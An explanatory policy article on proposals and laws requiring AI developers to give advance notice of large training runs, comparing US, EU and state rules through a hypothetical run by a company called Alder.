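# Advance public notice and comment before large AI training runs

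## What it means to announce a training run before it starts

A training run is a planned computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, usually tell the public about a model when they release it, after training has ended. With advance notice, a developer would publish or file with an authority, before the run, a statement of what it intends to train, on what data, with how much computing power and under what safeguards. With notice and comment, outsiders would also get a fixed time to respond to the plan before the developer could go ahead. Regulators in the United States already publish draft rules for comment, and medical researchers register clinical trials before they enrol patients. In AI the arrangement is mostly a proposal, though some laws and bills now include parts of it.

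How informative a notice could be depends on how much the developer has decided when it files, so it helps to know how a large model is developed.

### From small experiments to release

Training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, according to MIT's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, so developers first test designs and datasets on small, cheap models. They then use scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its performance, to estimate how well a much larger model will perform. Magnusson (2025), in *DataDecide*, says this stage happens behind the scenes at every AI lab. To make some of it public, Magnusson's institute, Ai2, released a set of small models trained on 25 different datasets.

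The later stages are easiest to follow in a model whose makers published nearly everything, as the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did. Their paper, *K2-Horizon* (2026), covers six models and comes with the data, code and training logs. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Pre-training came first and used most of the computing power. The model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The size of a run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per token for each parameter in use. This model uses about 23.6 billion of its parameters at a time, so the estimate for pre-training is roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

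Mid-training then added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including longer documents and examples of a model working as an agent. Frontier models now generally have such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), but developers have published little about how they build it.

Post-training shapes what the model does. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The specialists covered areas such as web search, tool use and scientific reasoning. The team merged them into one model, looked for what it still did badly, and trained it further on demonstrations aimed at those gaps. All this took 13.3 days of running time, which is short given how much it affects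 the model. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, the focus of recent capability gains is increasingly on post-training.

A company tests a model throughout development, with safety checks towards the end. It may then use the model internally, for example to write code, before releasing it to customers or posting the parameters for anyone to download. An announcement at release therefore comes after both training and any internal use.

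### What the developer has settled by then

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things a company could disclose in advance:

- when training will start and end
- the expected computing power
- what is in the pre-training data
- the expected capabilities and risks
- how the company will watch for surprises during the run
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and what powers it
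- the security measures
- who will test the model, with what support and for how long

Belfield argues that companies already have all of this, because nobody starts such an expensive project without a plan. That seems right for data, computing power and the test plan. It is mostly right for containment, the measures that keep the model and its parameters from getting out. But Belfield's security item mainly covers protecting them from thieves and saboteurs, and a developer would also have to decide beforehand what the model itself can access during training.

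Training objectives are harder to announce in advance. The pre-training objective, predicting the next token, is fixed, and readers learn almost nothing from it. The scoring rules used in post-training are the objectives that matter for behaviour, but a developer may still be writing them when pre-training begins. The K2 Team, for example, aimed its last round of training at faults it could only find by testing the merged model.

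Even choices that seemed settled can change during a run. The K2 Team chose its data mix based on small experiments, then changed it after 7 of the 15 trillion tokens, raising the share of web text and replacing some source code with worked reasoning about code. It also rewound the run to an earlier saved copy 40 times, mostly after the model's error had suddenly jumped. Nobody would want a new notice for each rewind, but it is less clear whether the change in data mix should require one.

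Marin, a laboratory that does its work in public, changed its plans more while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Its retrospective describes a policy of making "evidence-driven changes mid-flight". The team lost access to some of its chips and moved to others. At step 80,000 the training became too unstable to continue, and after attempts to fix the problem failed, the team switched to a different architecture, carrying over what the model had learned. Near the end it replaced the mathematics data. A notice filed on the first day would have correctly described the main pre-training data but not the chips, the architecture or the final data mix.

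### Five duties, one imaginary run

People use "notice" for several different obligations. Suppose a company called Alder plans to start a four-month pre-training run on 1 June. The dataset includes a large collection of virus genomes, and Alder has booked one outside group for two weeks of testing at the end of the run. A university virologist would think including the genomes was a bad idea if she knew about them.

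Under **confidential notice**, Alder sends its plan to a government office. Officials can ask questions, reserve their own testers for October and warn the agency that defends against hackers, but the virologist isn't told. The run starts on 1 June even if the office objects.

Under **public notice**, Alder posts the plan on its website, where the virologist, journalists and Alder's competitors can now read it. She can write an article or call her representative. Alder has no duty to consider her views, and unless the rule sets a minimum lead time, it could start training the same day.

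Under notice with comment, Alder publishes its plan on 1 April, accepts written responses until 1 May, and cannot start training before then. The virologist now has somewhere to send her objection before the run begins. Whether Alder must answer her depends on how the rule is written, but it is free to keep the genomes either way.

Under **notice with a waiting period**, Alder files its plan on 1 April and must wait 60 days before starting the run. The delay gives an authority time to read the plan and to intervene if another law allows it. The filing may be confidential, in which case the virologist still can't read it. If the authority doesn't respond within the 60 days, Alder can start the run.

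Under **pre-approval**, Alder cannot start until the authority agrees, so it must wait if the authority doesn't reply. The authority can also require Alder to remove the genomes as a condition of approval. The virologist has a say only if the authority chooses to consult people like her.

The last step, from a waiting period to pre-approval, is the biggest, because a run that could go ahead unless the authority stopped it now cannot begin until the authority approves it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats registration and reporting as a way for regulators to see what companies are building. It separately discusses development licences as one possible way to enforce safety standards, with a risk of overregulation. An objection to licensing is therefore not necessarily an objection to notice, and supporters of public comment should not expect it to stop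 a run by itself.

A legislator can combine the duties, for instance by requiring a public summary, a fuller confidential file and a comment window during the waiting period.

### Why give notice early

The most straightforward reason to announce a run before it starts is that other people can prepare. Belfield mentions police, schools and job-retraining services, as well as outside testers, who could plan their work if they knew when training would end. K2-Horizon's timetable supports this, at least for testers. Testers who learned of the flagship only when post-training began would have had about two weeks of computing time before the finished model was ready to test. Notice before pre-training would have given them much longer.

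Another reason is that changes are much easier to make before the run than after it. For example, the data for Marin's final phase of training, which ran for 32,000 steps and about a trillion tokens, included questions from a well-known mathematics test that the team was using to measure the model. The team discovered this, along with a fault in how it shuffled the data, only after seeing strange scores. It discarded the phase, equal to a sixth of all the tokens used to train the finished model, and ran it again.

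A reader of the plan probably would not have caught the problem. Marin had corrected its processing code to leave out the offending file, but an old copy was still on the cluster, so the plan would have looked fine. The unstable architecture is a better case for early comment. Other teams had already reported that normalising part of the model's attention mechanism makes large runs more stable. Marin had considered doing this but left it out because a smaller model had trained well without it, and added it only later. An outsider with the right experience could have argued for including it before training began. However, when outsiders did comment on the early signs of trouble, some thought the run was doomed and others thought it looked acceptable.

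These were engineering faults. Public examples of outsiders catching a safety fault in a frontier training plan are hard to find, which is unsurprising, since companies do not publish the plans.

A third reason is that a dated promise can be checked. If Alder announces in April that outside testers will get two weeks, anyone can ask in October whether they did. Belfield adds that readers can check the figures in a notice against each other and question any that don't fit, because scaling laws relate computing power, the amount of data, the length of the run and the expected capability. Developers can keep detailed records of a run. Marin posts its experiments publicly as it runs them, and Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a system that logs the settings, code versions and datasets at every step, through all the restarts and the change of architecture. Disclosure is harder for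 companies that, unlike Marin, have trade secrets to protect. Belfield accepts that they may regard even their training dates as commercially sensitive, and would give some details only to governments or other trusted bodies.

### The main doubt

The main doubt about advance notice is that nobody knows much of importance before training. Anderljung and colleagues say that one of the basic difficulties in regulating frontier AI is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Post-training makes the problem worse. In experiments in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, measurements of models before post-training did not reliably predict their performance afterward. If developers cannot predict the finished model from a half-finished one, a forecast made before training starts deserves even less trust.

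Some things are predictable, though. For a series of models called Delphi, Marin registered in advance a forecast of its largest run's final loss, which is the model's average error at predicting the next token. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the public description of one model in the series, the forecast came within 0.2% of the true value and used 300 times less computing power than the run itself. Loss is useful to an engineer, but the virologist wants to know whether the model could help somebody build a pathogen, and she can't learn that from the loss.

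A developer knows what it will put into a run and can often forecast the loss closely. It knows much less about what the model will be able to do, and even less about how it will behave. This uncertainty affects the three reasons for advance notice to different degrees. Testers can schedule their work, and critics can hold a company to its promises, without any forecast of capability. Catching faults early is affected more, because it works only for faults that show in the plan, as the genomes would.

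### Where the idea came from

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that at some point it might be important to get "independent review before starting to train future systems". OpenAI uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean systems generally smarter than humans. The company did not say who would do the review or whether a bad review would stop a run, so it could have meant either comment or pre-approval. The post also said major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale, which confidential notice would provide, and called for "public consultation for major decisions". It gave no dates for any of these steps. Astral Codex Ten's sceptical reply, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the post to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat.

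For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt, and 51 replied. Forty of the 51 (78.4%) agreed that these companies should register upcoming training runs above a certain size "with an appropriate state actor", and five (9.8%) disagreed.

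The experts agreed with nearly every statement in the survey, and this one had less support than most. On a scale from −2 to 2 it averaged 1.06, against 1.39 for the whole list, and ranked 43rd of 50. It was also the least popular of the statements about how companies develop models. Schuett and colleagues guess that respondents were unsure which state actor would be appropriate, which the survey had deliberately left open. Company staff supported the statement less (0.87) than academics did (1.64), though with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant. The experts were keener on having companies assess the risks before training a powerful model, with 94.1% agreeing, than on having them tell a government beforehand.

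The statement on registration did not cover whether the public should be able to see the filing or comment on it. One respondent, when asked what the list had missed, came a little closer to public notice by proposing that companies register the computing power, data and number of parameters of their big runs in advance.

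## What laws and proposals ask for before training

The European Union already requires some notice of large training runs. The United States came close to requiring more, then dropped the idea in 2025. Most other rules for frontier AI apply later, when a company is about to release a model or has started using it internally. To compare these laws and proposals, suppose Alder's run, due to start on 1 June, will take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a hundred times what the K2 Team used to pre-train its largest model, and it exceeds every compute threshold discussed below.

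### Washington's quarterly reports

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who owned the model's weights (its parameters), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

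The U.S. Department of Commerce began with a mandatory survey in January 2024, then proposed to make the reporting routine. Its draft regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register that September, covered very large computing clusters and any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that a company was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The department expected at most 15 companies to exceed these thresholds.

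Companies would have reported their plans for the next six months by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year. The report could have been a short email. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would then have sent questions about the training plans, security and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

If Alder had already planned its June run in January, the bureau would have heard about it more than four months ahead. If Alder had first reported the run on 15 April and received the questions on 1 May, its answers would have been due on 31 May, the day before training began. But if Alder had decided on the run in late April, its first report would not have been due until 15 July, six weeks into training. The draft had no waiting period, so Alder could always have started training before answering.

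The bureau would have kept companies' reports under the rule confidential. It justified the rule by saying that military suppliers would depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether the models were safe and secure. That aim gave it little reason to involve the public, though anyone could comment on the draft rule until 11 October 2024.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. The rule's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents collect information from industry. Another administration could therefore try to revive the rule without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

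### Europe's two-week deadline

Of the laws now in force, Article 52 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A model with such capabilities is classified as having "systemic risk", which places extra duties on the company. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will.

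This is advance notice because the duty applies when a company learns that its model *will* meet the condition. A company books computing power for a large run well ahead, so it normally knows long in advance that it will pass the threshold. The Act's preamble makes the same point, and in its 2025 guidelines the Commission tells companies to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts.

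If Alder settles its plan on 1 April, it must notify the Commission by 15 April, about six weeks before training starts. If it settles the plan on 25 May, the deadline is 8 June, a week after training starts. Article 52 sets no minimum lead time or waiting period, so how much warning the Commission gets depends on how early the company settles its plan.

The notification also has to contain only the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for most companies means an estimate of computing power. A company may add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Alder would not have to mention the virus genomes, so even an official who read the filing carefully might not learn about them. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk but not the notifications, and the public has no opportunity to comment on a planned run.

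The Act is also a product law, written for companies that put models on the European market. It is hard to apply when a developer trains a model for its own research and has not decided whether to sell it.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than either of these by requiring some public disclosure before training. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test the model and avoid causing critical harm. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and send a copy to the state's attorney general.

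An earlier version of the bill, from February 2024, was stricter. It required a developer to determine, before training, whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities in the model. A developer that couldn't had to take on a longer list of duties, and had to delay training if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would have made these judgements themselves and certified them to a new state office. Legislators removed both the determination and the office before they passed the bill. The determination would have been hard to make honestly, because no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

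CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that SB 1047 also placed duties on compute providers and auditors, whereas the later California and New York laws cover only developers. A company renting out a large cluster would have had to check who its customer was and whether the customer meant to train a covered model. A regulator could have used records of these checks to find a run that a developer had failed to disclose.

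The virologist would probably have learned from Alder's protocol what kinds of tests Alder planned and what harms it was worried about. She might not have learned about the genomes, because the bill required safety procedures, not a description of the data, and Alder could redact what it published. The bill also didn't require Alder to wait between publishing the protocol and starting training, or to take comments.

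Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to regulating models by size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. He did not argue there against requiring paperwork before training, but the laws that followed dropped that requirement.

### The state laws that passed

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has applied since January 2026. Its core requirement, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, is that each large developer publicly post a company-wide plan called a frontier AI framework. The plan describes how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. It also covers security for unreleased model weights, which matters during training.

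SB 53 can apply to a company before it has a finished model, because the law's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the framework describes how the company handles risk in general. Alder could publish one in January and start its run in June without mentioning the run either time. The report on a particular model is due when the developer releases that model. Large developers also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but these cover models that already exist.

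In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI rules elsewhere in the country and abroad. That has partly happened already in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act close to California's law before signing it in December 2025. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but not to announce training runs. An earlier version of the bill included a limited duty of this kind, which would have required a developer not yet covered by the law to publish a safety protocol before training a model large enough to bring the developer under it.

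Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a guide by Rep. Lori Trahan's office to a federal bill, groups it with SB 53 and RAISE as a closely related statute on matters such as transparency, auditing and incident reporting. This suggests that SB 315 follows the same pattern, in which the developer publishes general safety procedures and reports on models it has already trained, but the description is too brief to rule out further requirements.

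### The FRONTIER Act

By December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as covering topics from AI literacy to international standards, with frontier models the part that mattered most to many companies. Obernolte introduced the narrower bill in July. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July.

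As introduced, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require large developers to register. The public registry would list companies rather than individual training runs. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it.

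The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) can allow a company to start training before it publishes its framework. The bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after the law has been in effect for some time has 90 days to publish its framework. If the June run were Alder's first at this scale, and Alder met the spending and revenue tests, the framework would be due on 30 August, a month before the run ended. SB 1047 would have required a similar document before the run started on 1 June.

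The bill does let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model's development if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension may last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 on a final one. It seems doubtful that the Secretary could use this power to stop Alder's run before it starts, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and no such model exists on 31 May.

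The bill also provides no routine way for the Secretary to learn that a run is coming. The best source would be an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that assesses the very largest developers and may see their unredacted records at any time. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. But it assesses a company's safety measures as a whole and has no duty to review each plan before training. Without a notice requirement, the Secretary's emergency power would depend heavily on somebody inside or near the company raising the alarm.

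Trahan has since published a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of the three bills for the newsletter *Transformer*, describes it as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

The original bill would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk transparency, which would probably have ruled out a state law requiring notice before training. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws, so under it California could bring back a pre-training duty even if Congress never adopts one.

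### Approval at release, and limits on growth

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would set up full licensing, but developers would need a licence only to release a model. Alder could train for four months without telling anyone and would need permission only before offering the model to customers.

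The federal government already does something like this without a statute. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described an administration framework that amounted to licensing models. The government had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise that approach. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

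The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican), would apply closer to training than a release licence does. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, including for internal use, which a release licence doesn't cover. The evaluators still couldn't begin testing until a model existed.

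Another provision could apply earlier. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards and testing, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources they put into building them. If CAISI made Alder limit computing power, the most obvious resource to restrict, Alder would have to disclose part of its plan before the run and could not lawfully go ahead with a run that exceeded the limit. Whether this became a form of advance notice would depend on what CAISI asked for and when. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the three but note that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, though emergency halting powers would take effect almost immediately.

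None of the bill's sponsors has presented advance notice of training runs as a goal. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that companies should be able to show they have prepared properly before their systems are widely used, and Beyer invites experts to send feedback on the bill. Outsiders can therefore help shape the law, but they would have no say on training runs conducted under it.

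### What companies have offered

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying this out, except for sensitive information, and to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield took the title of his paper from this commitment. The promise covers the period before a run, but a company could read "as appropriate" as permission to do very little, and no authority checks whether it complies.

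In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

That wait is unusual because it applies to how a company uses a finished model in its research, rather than to a filing or the start of a run. If Alder's new model were a big step up, Alder would have to wait before using it to write training code for its successor. Officials would have two or three months to examine an existing model, which avoids much of the trouble with forecasting. A government can only block a training run it knows about, however, so the power to block one would require either notice from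 the company or evaluators close enough to see the plan. A rule along these lines would probably include confidential notice, even if it didn't use that term. The outline does not include a role for the public.

OpenAI described its own controls the same month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and has tightened security around training, for example by cutting off live internet access. In 2023 OpenAI had suggested that independent review before training might one day be important, but its current reviews and safety cases are internal and cover models it has already trained.

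Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a framework that would require companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, October 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This disclosure might reveal a good deal about how fast a company expects to move, but it would not amount to notice of a particular training run.

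### Registries, approvals and Belfield's progression

Academics and policy researchers have proposed starting earlier than legislators have. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published with the Carnegie Endowment, that governments could not regulate models sensibly without knowing which ones existed, so registration should come first. *AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, developed the idea, drawing on registries in other industries. Its proposed registry would record a model's architecture and size and the computing power and data used to train it. To encourage companies to register, the paper proposes requiring third parties to use only registered models.

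But a model registry gives advance notice of training runs only if companies register planned runs and update the details afterwards. If registration is due at release, officials learn only about models that already exist, and the penalty of losing business partners has no effect until a company has something to sell. Most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023 supported registering runs in advance.

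Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes much stronger rules for the largest projects. A company would need a regulator's approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring after that. Salvador bases this on how American agencies approve drugs and aircraft. The paper acknowledges difficulties, including deciding what evidence would show that a model is ready, running reliable experiments on it, and letting harmless projects through without excessive procedure.

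Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that drug approval works because there is a definite product that can be tested for known kinds of harm. With frontier AI, the product is hard to define, many parties contribute to it, and nobody knows how to assign probabilities to some of the harms. These objections apply most strongly to requiring approval before training, when the regulator has to judge a plan because there is no model to test. They apply only weakly to requiring notice, because an official who receives a filing doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe.

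This difference in difficulty is a good reason to add requirements in stages, and Belfield sets out a progression from notification to risk assessment to pre-approval. At the risk assessment stage, Alder would have to describe what might go wrong, including what a model trained on virus genomes could help somebody do.

Each step could help produce the knowledge that the next one needs. Officials who have read a few years of notifications will have some idea of what a normal plan looks like, and can ask for better risk assessments. A regulator that has compared many risk assessments with the finished models will know how far to trust them. Without that knowledge, approval would be largely guesswork. But the process could stop at notification, or AI could advance faster than officials learn.

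Existing law is still at the early stages of this progression. Article 52 requires a limited form of notification, and the Commerce rule would have required a fuller one. SB 1047 combined a little of the second stage with publication. No country covered here requires approval before training, although the US government now does something similar for releases.

### Where the public comes in

As far as their texts and published descriptions show, none of these laws, bills, company policies and proposals invites the public to comment on a particular training run. SB 1047 came closest. It would have let the public read a redacted safety protocol before training, but would not have given them a formal way to respond.

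American law invites public comment when agencies write rules. The Commerce Department asked for views on its draft reporting rule, including how often companies should report and how to store the information they sent. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would make the new Under Secretary follow the same procedure when writing regulations. The public could argue about which runs a rule should cover but would not be told about the runs themselves.

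| Instrument | Trigger | What the developer reports, and when | Who sees it | Comment on a run? | Must training wait? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developing, or intending to develop, a dual-use foundation model | Ongoing and planned training, on a continuing basis | Commerce Department | No | No | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department draft rule | Run above 10²⁶ FLOP, current or planned within six months | Plans, every quarter | Bureau of Industry and Security, in confidence | No | No | Never final |
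| EU AI Act, Article 52 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | That the model meets the threshold, within two weeks of meeting it or knowing it will | European Commission; the public gets a list of models | No | No | In force |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Safety protocol, before training | Attorney general; redacted copy for the public | No | Until the protocol and safeguards are ready | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
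| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for large companies | General framework; model report at release | Public; state office for internal-use risks | No | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in California; incidents within 72 hours | Public and state authorities | No | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | No known report before training | Not applicable | None known | None known | Enacted |
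| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with tiers by revenue and spending | General framework; model report at release | Public, with redactions; Commerce Department | No | Only under an emergency order, if that reaches unstarted runs | Went to House committee in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier models | Independent assessment; no known notice of runs | Verification organisations and Commerce Department | None known | No general wait; government may block dangerous models | Proposed |
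| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Application for approval before release | Commerce Department | None known | No, but release must | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government testing before internal or external use | Evaluators inside companies | None known | Possibly, through limits on development | Discussion draft |
| Seoul commitments | Frontier models | Risk assessment, before training "as appropriate" | Public in part; trusted bodies | No | No | Voluntary |
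| Amodei's plan | Frontier labs; the wait applies to much stronger models | Risk assessments | Government and evaluators | None proposed | If government blocks it; 60–90 days before a new model helps build the next | Proposal |
| OpenAI's review gates | Model moving to staff use or release | Safety case or review at each move | The company | No | No | Company policy |
| Model registries | Large models | Size, data and computing power, on registration | Government | None proposed | No | Proposal |
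| Salvador's approval gates | Largest projects | Application before training and before deployment | Regulator | None proposed | Yes | Proposal |
| Belfield's progression | Frontier runs | Notice before training, later a risk assessment | Public for some details, governments for others | None proposed | Only at the pre-approval stage | Proposal |

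## Deciding which runs are covered and what the notice must say

Most of the laws and bills above use a compute threshold to determine whom they cover. This suits advance notice in one respect, because a developer can use two numbers in its own plan to calculate the size of a run before it starts.

### The size of Alder's run

The rule of thumb used earlier for the K2 Team's model can be written as a formula:

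C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. For every token, the chips multiply by each parameter and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

Suppose Alder's model will use a trillion parameters at a time (10¹²) and train on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10¹³). Pre-training then takes 6 × 10¹² × 4 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a more exact figure than the 2 × 10²⁶ used so far.

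Alder has 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. This is lower than their advertised speed, which can be more than twice what a large run achieves because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. Together the chips deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP a second, so pre-training takes six million seconds, or about 69 days. If nothing goes wrong, it lasts from 1 June to 9 August.

Alder also plans 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The model first generates attempts at tasks, which takes two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, which takes six. If Alder trains on every token the model generates, the budget covers 12.5 trillion tokens of attempts. At the same speed this would take another 29 days, though chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text. Alder's four months on the cluster therefore cover both stages, with about three weeks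 to spare for restarts. The two stages total 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The formula leaves out some work, such as the extra calculation that long documents need and any training a developer has to repeat. This hardly matters for Alder, which is already more than three times over the American threshold, but the omitted work could push a company whose plan came to 9 × 10²⁵ operations over it.

### Why counting FLOP works less well than it did

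In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that nearly every major frontier AI rule is based on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs are what make models better. While that was true, regulation was easy because large runs needed scarce chips and energy that officials could track, only a few rich companies could afford them, and scaling laws roughly predicted how capable the resulting model would be. If companies find other ways to improve their models, a threshold designed for pre-training will miss those improvements.

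Part of this case is out of date. In early 2025, Caputo cited reports that the latest big pre-training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, perhaps because good text was running out. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says OpenAI has since fixed its pre-training problems. Alder's 40 trillion tokens would be nearly three times what leading models were trained on when Caputo was writing, but about 13% of one estimate of the world's stock of text.

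The argument holds even if pre-training still yields gains. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from post-training. If so, a rule that covered only pre-training would have required one notice for the base model and none for the much more capable models that followed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that this approach appealed to companies because, for a time, training models to reason gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than had been used to pre-train the base model. That report is second-hand, and Composer is a specialised model.

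The obvious fix is to count the compute used in every stage of training. The EU's threshold already refers to cumulative training compute, although Caputo thinks regulators would have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover the source of reasoning models' capability. A notice rule could explicitly include reinforcement learning.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to deal with. A student model with 10¹¹ active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of the American threshold, and might still be able to do much of what Alder's large model can.

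A trained model can also produce better answers by working longer on each one, and none of that computing counts as training. Epoch AI, a research group, writes in an essay that longer reasoning often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can solve this way. It adds that reinforcement learning can let a model solve tasks that no amount of extra reasoning would have solved, which is a good reason to keep counting it as training.

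With continual training, there may be no obvious moment to file the notice. A developer that adds a little training to the same model every week will eventually cross the threshold without ever having planned a large run.

Finally, the run that produces the finished model is only a small part of the work. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that final training runs accounted for a small share of research computing costs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies at the frontier spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, while followers can skip much of that work. Officials who read a notice about the final run would learn what Alder is about to build but very little about its experiments.

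### Spending, capability and AI research as triggers

A trigger based on spending would cover the experiments too. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

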